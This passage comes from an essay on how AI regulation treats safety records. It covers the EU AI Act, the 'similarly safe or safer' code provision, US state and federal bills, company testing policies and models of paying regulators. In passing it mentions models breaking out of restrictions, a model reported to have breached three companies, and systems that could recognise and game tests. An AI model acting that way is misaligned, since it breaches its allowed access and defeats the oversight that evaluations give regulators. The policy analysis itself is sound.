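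Safety testing with a duty to report the results belongs in the second group, so the argument applies directly to the office agent. An owner who cuts tests because there is little evidence of harm loses one of the main sources of such evidence.

The paper's main target is a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which holds that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. Bommasani and a larger group developed this position in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (*Science*, 2025). They argue that policy should be informed by evidence and should also speed up its production. Among other things, they want governments to encourage evaluation before release, monitor harms afterwards and protect outside researchers who look for faults.

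The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Neither argues that an absence of incidents is a reason to test less. Even the 2024 article called for adversarial testing, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. The two sides still disagree about whether a government may forbid or delay a release when nobody has yet observed the harm.

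Both positions have weak premises. A high standard of evidence is sensible only if evidence will arrive in time, which is likely for misdirected payments but unlikely for a weapon that works the first time someone uses it. The high standard is also much easier to defend if the regulator accepts test results as well as incidents, because otherwise it must disregard a test in which a model breaks out of its restrictions.

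Casper and colleagues emphasize conflicts of interest, reporting that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies. Those ties are a reason to check the article's claims, but they don't refute them. Casper and colleagues also compare recent remarks about AI with almost identical ones about tobacco from 1965 and the climate from 1990. The comparison shows how easily people can misuse a call for more evidence. But by 1965 doctors had large studies linking smoking to lung cancer, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

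Process rules may also be more burdensome than Casper and colleagues imply. They call the downside of requiring some companies to register unnecessarily "practically negligible", which is plausible for a form, but an outside assessment of an advanced model takes scarce experts and may delay a release by weeks. Regulators would also never have a reason to drop a useless requirement if ignorance always justified more documentation and an absence of harm never justified less. A requirement's own results would be a better reason to drop it than an absence of harm. For example, a regulator can abolish a report if nobody has learned anything from it in five years and someone has checked that it would have revealed a problem had there been one.

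### What a record changes under EU law

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, which it defines mainly by their use. For example, it lists agents that rank job applicants but not agents that pay invoices. The provider of a high-risk system must assess it against the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a *substantial modification*, meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Changes that the provider described and assessed in advance do not require a new assessment. If an outside body certified the system, the certificate expires after four or five years at most. A clean incident record, however long, does not exempt a provider from any of these requirements.

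The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities and collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, which the Act calls *post-market monitoring*. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risk. The law firm Cobalt describes it as a continuing obligation that takes continuous resources. Under the Act, an operating record supplements the original assessment but doesn't replace it.

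A company's record affects how often the authorities visit. Under the EU's general product safety rules, which also apply to AI systems, officials must consider a company's past violations when they decide what to check. This is Hampton's principle, and it works like the US inspection schedule for drug factories, in which inspectors visit factories with a good history less often but the tests stay the same.

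The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the main high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. It repealed nothing already in force and added two bans, though many people describe it as a relaxation. Cobalt attributes the delay to unfinished standards and guidelines. The delay did not require anyone to show that high-risk systems had a good safety record.

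The delay also means that manufacturers of certain regulated products containing AI will have two years of operating records before they have to meet the Act's full design and testing requirements. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws, lists monitoring and incident reporting as applying to AI in these products from August 2026. The main requirements start two years later. Manufacturers with clean records may be tempted to ask for further delay.

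The Act contains one real exemption for existing systems. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline. The exemption depends on when a system entered the market, so a system with a poor record qualifies as easily as one with a good record.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

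A provision in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the closest that current AI rules come to earned relief. The code's safety chapter is for developers of the most advanced models, which the EU AI Act identifies mainly by the computation used in training. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's chairs call it a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Before releasing a new model, a developer who signs it must normally assess the model's *systemic risks*, such as help with weapons or loss of human control.

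If the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through this process, the developer gets some relief:

- It doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The only other excuse is that it could not find a qualified one.
- It doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report on the model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.
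- It doesn't have to send the EU's AI Office the six-monthly updates to that report that the code otherwise requires for a developer's most capable models.

To qualify, the developer must compare the new model with a reference model that it knows in detail. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on relevant tests of dangerous capability. The developer must also know of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would increase the risk. A developer that qualifies still has its other duties, including reporting incidents, which it must do within two days if critical infrastructure is affected.

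A clean incident record does not help a model qualify as a reference model. A model used by a hundred million people without an incident has no advantage over one released last month, as long as both have passed the assessment. A serious incident can count against a model, though, because a model doesn't qualify if there are reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

The provision makes most sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an assessed model. If the larger model couldn't help anyone to make a pathogen, a smaller one with lower scores on the same tests probably can't either. The provision is less convincing for rare misbehaviour. Kaur's calculations show that equal scores on a few hundred test questions can't rule out a tenfold difference in the rate of a rare harm. A new model may also be no more skilled than the old one but more likely to break into a supplier's system.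 The code does mention tendencies, but a developer that hasn't looked for a difference can truthfully say it knows of none, and waiving the outside evaluation removes the people most likely to look for one.

### American state and federal rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. Each developer decides in its own framework what counts as a substantial modification.

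California's SB 53 is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that the state doesn't approve companies' frameworks. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), presents the law as an answer to the evidence dilemma. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence, so that later laws can be based on better information. This depends on the state learning about incidents, and the Hugging Face breach fell below California's reporting threshold.

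New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A previous violation raises the maximum fine from $1 million to $3 million. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028.

| Rule | What triggers a new assessment, audit or report | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Sale, substantial modification, expiry of a certificate | Use, change and time |
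| EU code for general-purpose models | New model, material change, six months, serious incident | Size, capability, time and bad record |
| California's SB 53 | New or substantially modified model, yearly review, serious incident | Size, change, time and bad record |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | Time |

No rule in the table lets a developer earn fewer assessments by avoiding incidents. The Illinois audits will continue every year whether or not anything has gone wrong. This protects against complacency, but an audit that finds nothing year after year may become a formality. It would be better if the law let auditors change what they examine.

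Legislators have relaxed AI rules for reasons unrelated to safety records. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on notices to consumers. The original had not yet taken effect, so legislators had no record under it to judge. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original, and that the privacy group EPIC thinks the new version removes important testing requirements.

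Federal review of AI models before release was still voluntary in early December 2026. An executive order of 2 June directs agencies to set up a framework under which developers can give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before other partners receive them. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials finalised the framework in August without publishing it.

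Ball considers the "voluntary" label misleading. He wrote in his June essay that the government had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears and had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies. Officials acted on what the models could do. Ball complains that nobody knew what a developer had to prove to get permission, and without a written standard, a company can't earn lighter oversight.

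In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. It isn't binding, but the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such commitments can shape what courts and customers regard as reasonable conduct. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027.

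Two bills in Congress would go further. One, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Secretary would not have to wait for an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stay in force.

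The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in November, would make developers submit certain models to the National Security Agency before release and again after a substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, or 60 with an extension. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would prevent a slow agency from blocking a release indefinitely, but it would also allow a model to be released without a completed review because the agency had too few inspectors.

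### When companies reassess their own models

The first safety policies of the large AI companies set fixed intervals for testing. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for evaluations whenever a model's *effective compute* (training computation adjusted for better methods) doubled. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and every three months of further training. Anthropic's 2023 policy used a fourfold increase or three months, and in 2024 the company extended the three months to six.

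Since 2025 the companies have relied more on judgement:

- **OpenAI's** framework of April 2025 covers every new frontier model that it plans to release. It also covers a significant change in how people can use an existing model, and minor updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. A new assessment is unnecessary if an earlier report on safeguards already deals with the risk.
- **Google DeepMind's** framework of September 2025 requires a review of the safety case before an outside release if a model has reached a critical level of dangerous capability. It extends such reviews to some large-scale uses inside the company.
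- **Anthropic's** policy of February 2026 replaced much of the old system with regular reports on the risk from all its models, due every three to six months. It also weakened an earlier commitment to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic's reason was that competitors might carry on regardless, not that its own models had caused no harm.

None of these policies lists a period of deployment without incidents as grounds for skipping an assessment. A company can still rely on past deployment informally by arguing that a new model resembles an older one that has caused no trouble. OpenAI's rule is in effect a private version of "similarly safe or safer", and OpenAI judges the similarity itself.

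The newer triggers catch important changes that fixed intervals miss. Giving an existing model access to a bank account changes a great deal, for example, while doubling the computation may change little. The disadvantage is that outsiders can no longer easily check whether an assessment is overdue. A company under pressure to release a model also has a reason to conclude that it isn't much more capable than the last one.

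### Paying regulators when nothing goes wrong

How Ball's private inspectors are paid could determine whether they keep inspecting after a few years without incidents. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) study this in *Both Eyes Open* with a mathematical model of a *regulatory market*, in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire a licensed private regulator to check that they meet them.

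Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection methods. In the main example, a careful regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a careless one never does. Being careful costs the regulator 1 unit of profit. AI companies see which kind of regulator they face, then choose whether to be safe or cut corners. They may always be safe, always cut corners, or be safe only when the regulator is careful. Cutting corners lets a company develop AI faster and perhaps win the market, at some risk of disaster. Over time, regulators and companies copy the most profitable strategies.

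Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay regulators. A *bounty incentive* pays only for catching an unsafe company. A *vigilant incentive* always pays, but the government takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. Suppose the payment is 1.2 units and the companies are safe only under a careful regulator:

| | Careful regulator's profit | Careless regulator's profit |
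|---|---|---|
| Bounty incentive | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant incentive | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a careful regulator deters companies from cutting corners, so it has nobody to catch and loses money. It then stops investing, and the companies go back to cutting corners. In the model, regulators and companies tend to stay in that state, with few violations on record because nobody can detect them. Under the vigilant incentive, the careful regulator earns more because the government pays for deterrence even when there is nothing to catch.

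Like the bounty, the manager's proposal treats a year without findings as a year in which the testers contributed nothing, although their work may be the reason there were none.

The vigilant incentive depends on the government finding out when a regulator has missed something. In the example, a payment above 1 unit is enough if the government always finds out. If it finds out only one time in five, a careless regulator keeps its payment the other four times, so the payment has to exceed 5 units for care to be more profitable. Bova and colleagues accept that governments would need strong monitoring of their own. A government that lacks it would save little by handing inspection to private firms.

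Oversight can also be excessive in the model. When the risk of disaster is low and cutting corners speeds up development greatly, society in the model is better off if companies take the risk. A single government regulator with the same detection rate deters unsafe behaviour more reliably than a market of private regulators, but it also punishes companies in these low-risk cases. Private regulators tend to stop being careful in such cases because it isn't profitable. This advantage of the private market shrinks if a disaster would hurt outsiders. Once the harm to outsiders reaches about 20% of the benefit of having the new AI early, excessive regulation is no longer an important concern in the model.

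These results depend on simplifications, since real companies can't see exactly how hard a regulator is trying, and companies that choose their own regulator may prefer a lenient one. Bova and colleagues point to the credit-rating agencies that failed to notice new risks before the financial crisis of 2007–08. The model is most useful as a warning that paying inspectors by the number of faults they find can remove the deterrent that keeps faults rare.

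### Making review compulsory once it works

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed making oversight stricter once the tests themselves had a good record. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers whose models exceed certain benchmark scores would at first submit those models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown its tests to be "effective and robust", models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he hoped to see the body at work before the end of the year.

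The relevant track record here is that of the tests rather than the AI systems, and Hassabis doesn't explain how anyone would judge it. If the first twenty or so reviewed models caused no disasters, that would prove little about the tests. The body could learn more by running its tests on models that researchers had deliberately made dangerous, or by comparing its predictions with what released models later did.

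The voluntary period could also make the tests look effective even if they had never been tried on a developer who wanted to evade them, because the most careful developers are likely to volunteer first. A reader commenting on Gary Marcus's *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* recalls that Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and behave differently during it. Hassabis wants the body eventually to write its own secret tests, which would be harder to prepare for. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has called for testing before release since 2023, welcomes the plan but wants testing to be compulsory, transparent and independent. Keeping tests secret conflicts with transparency, though the body could publish each test after retiring it.

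Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a federal agency that could block model releases from the day it opens, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). While nobody knows how good the tests are, Hassabis's plan exposes the public to models whose developers chose not to submit them, whereas under Amodei's, developers lose time and money whenever an untried test wrongly stops a safe model. Amodei's plan is safer if wrongly stopping a model would delay it by a few weeks at worst, but releasing a dangerous one could cause a large, irreversible loss. Hassabis's plan would waste less time and money on models that could do only limited damage.

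Britain may similarly replace voluntary rules with binding ones if the record is bad. Its AI Security Institute examines advanced models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that in August 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three companies, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the government would consider binding regulation if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. This follows Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, except that Narayan didn't say what kind of failure would be enough. Developers therefore can't tell which incident would bring the new rules, and ministers can decide after each one that it wasn't serious enough.
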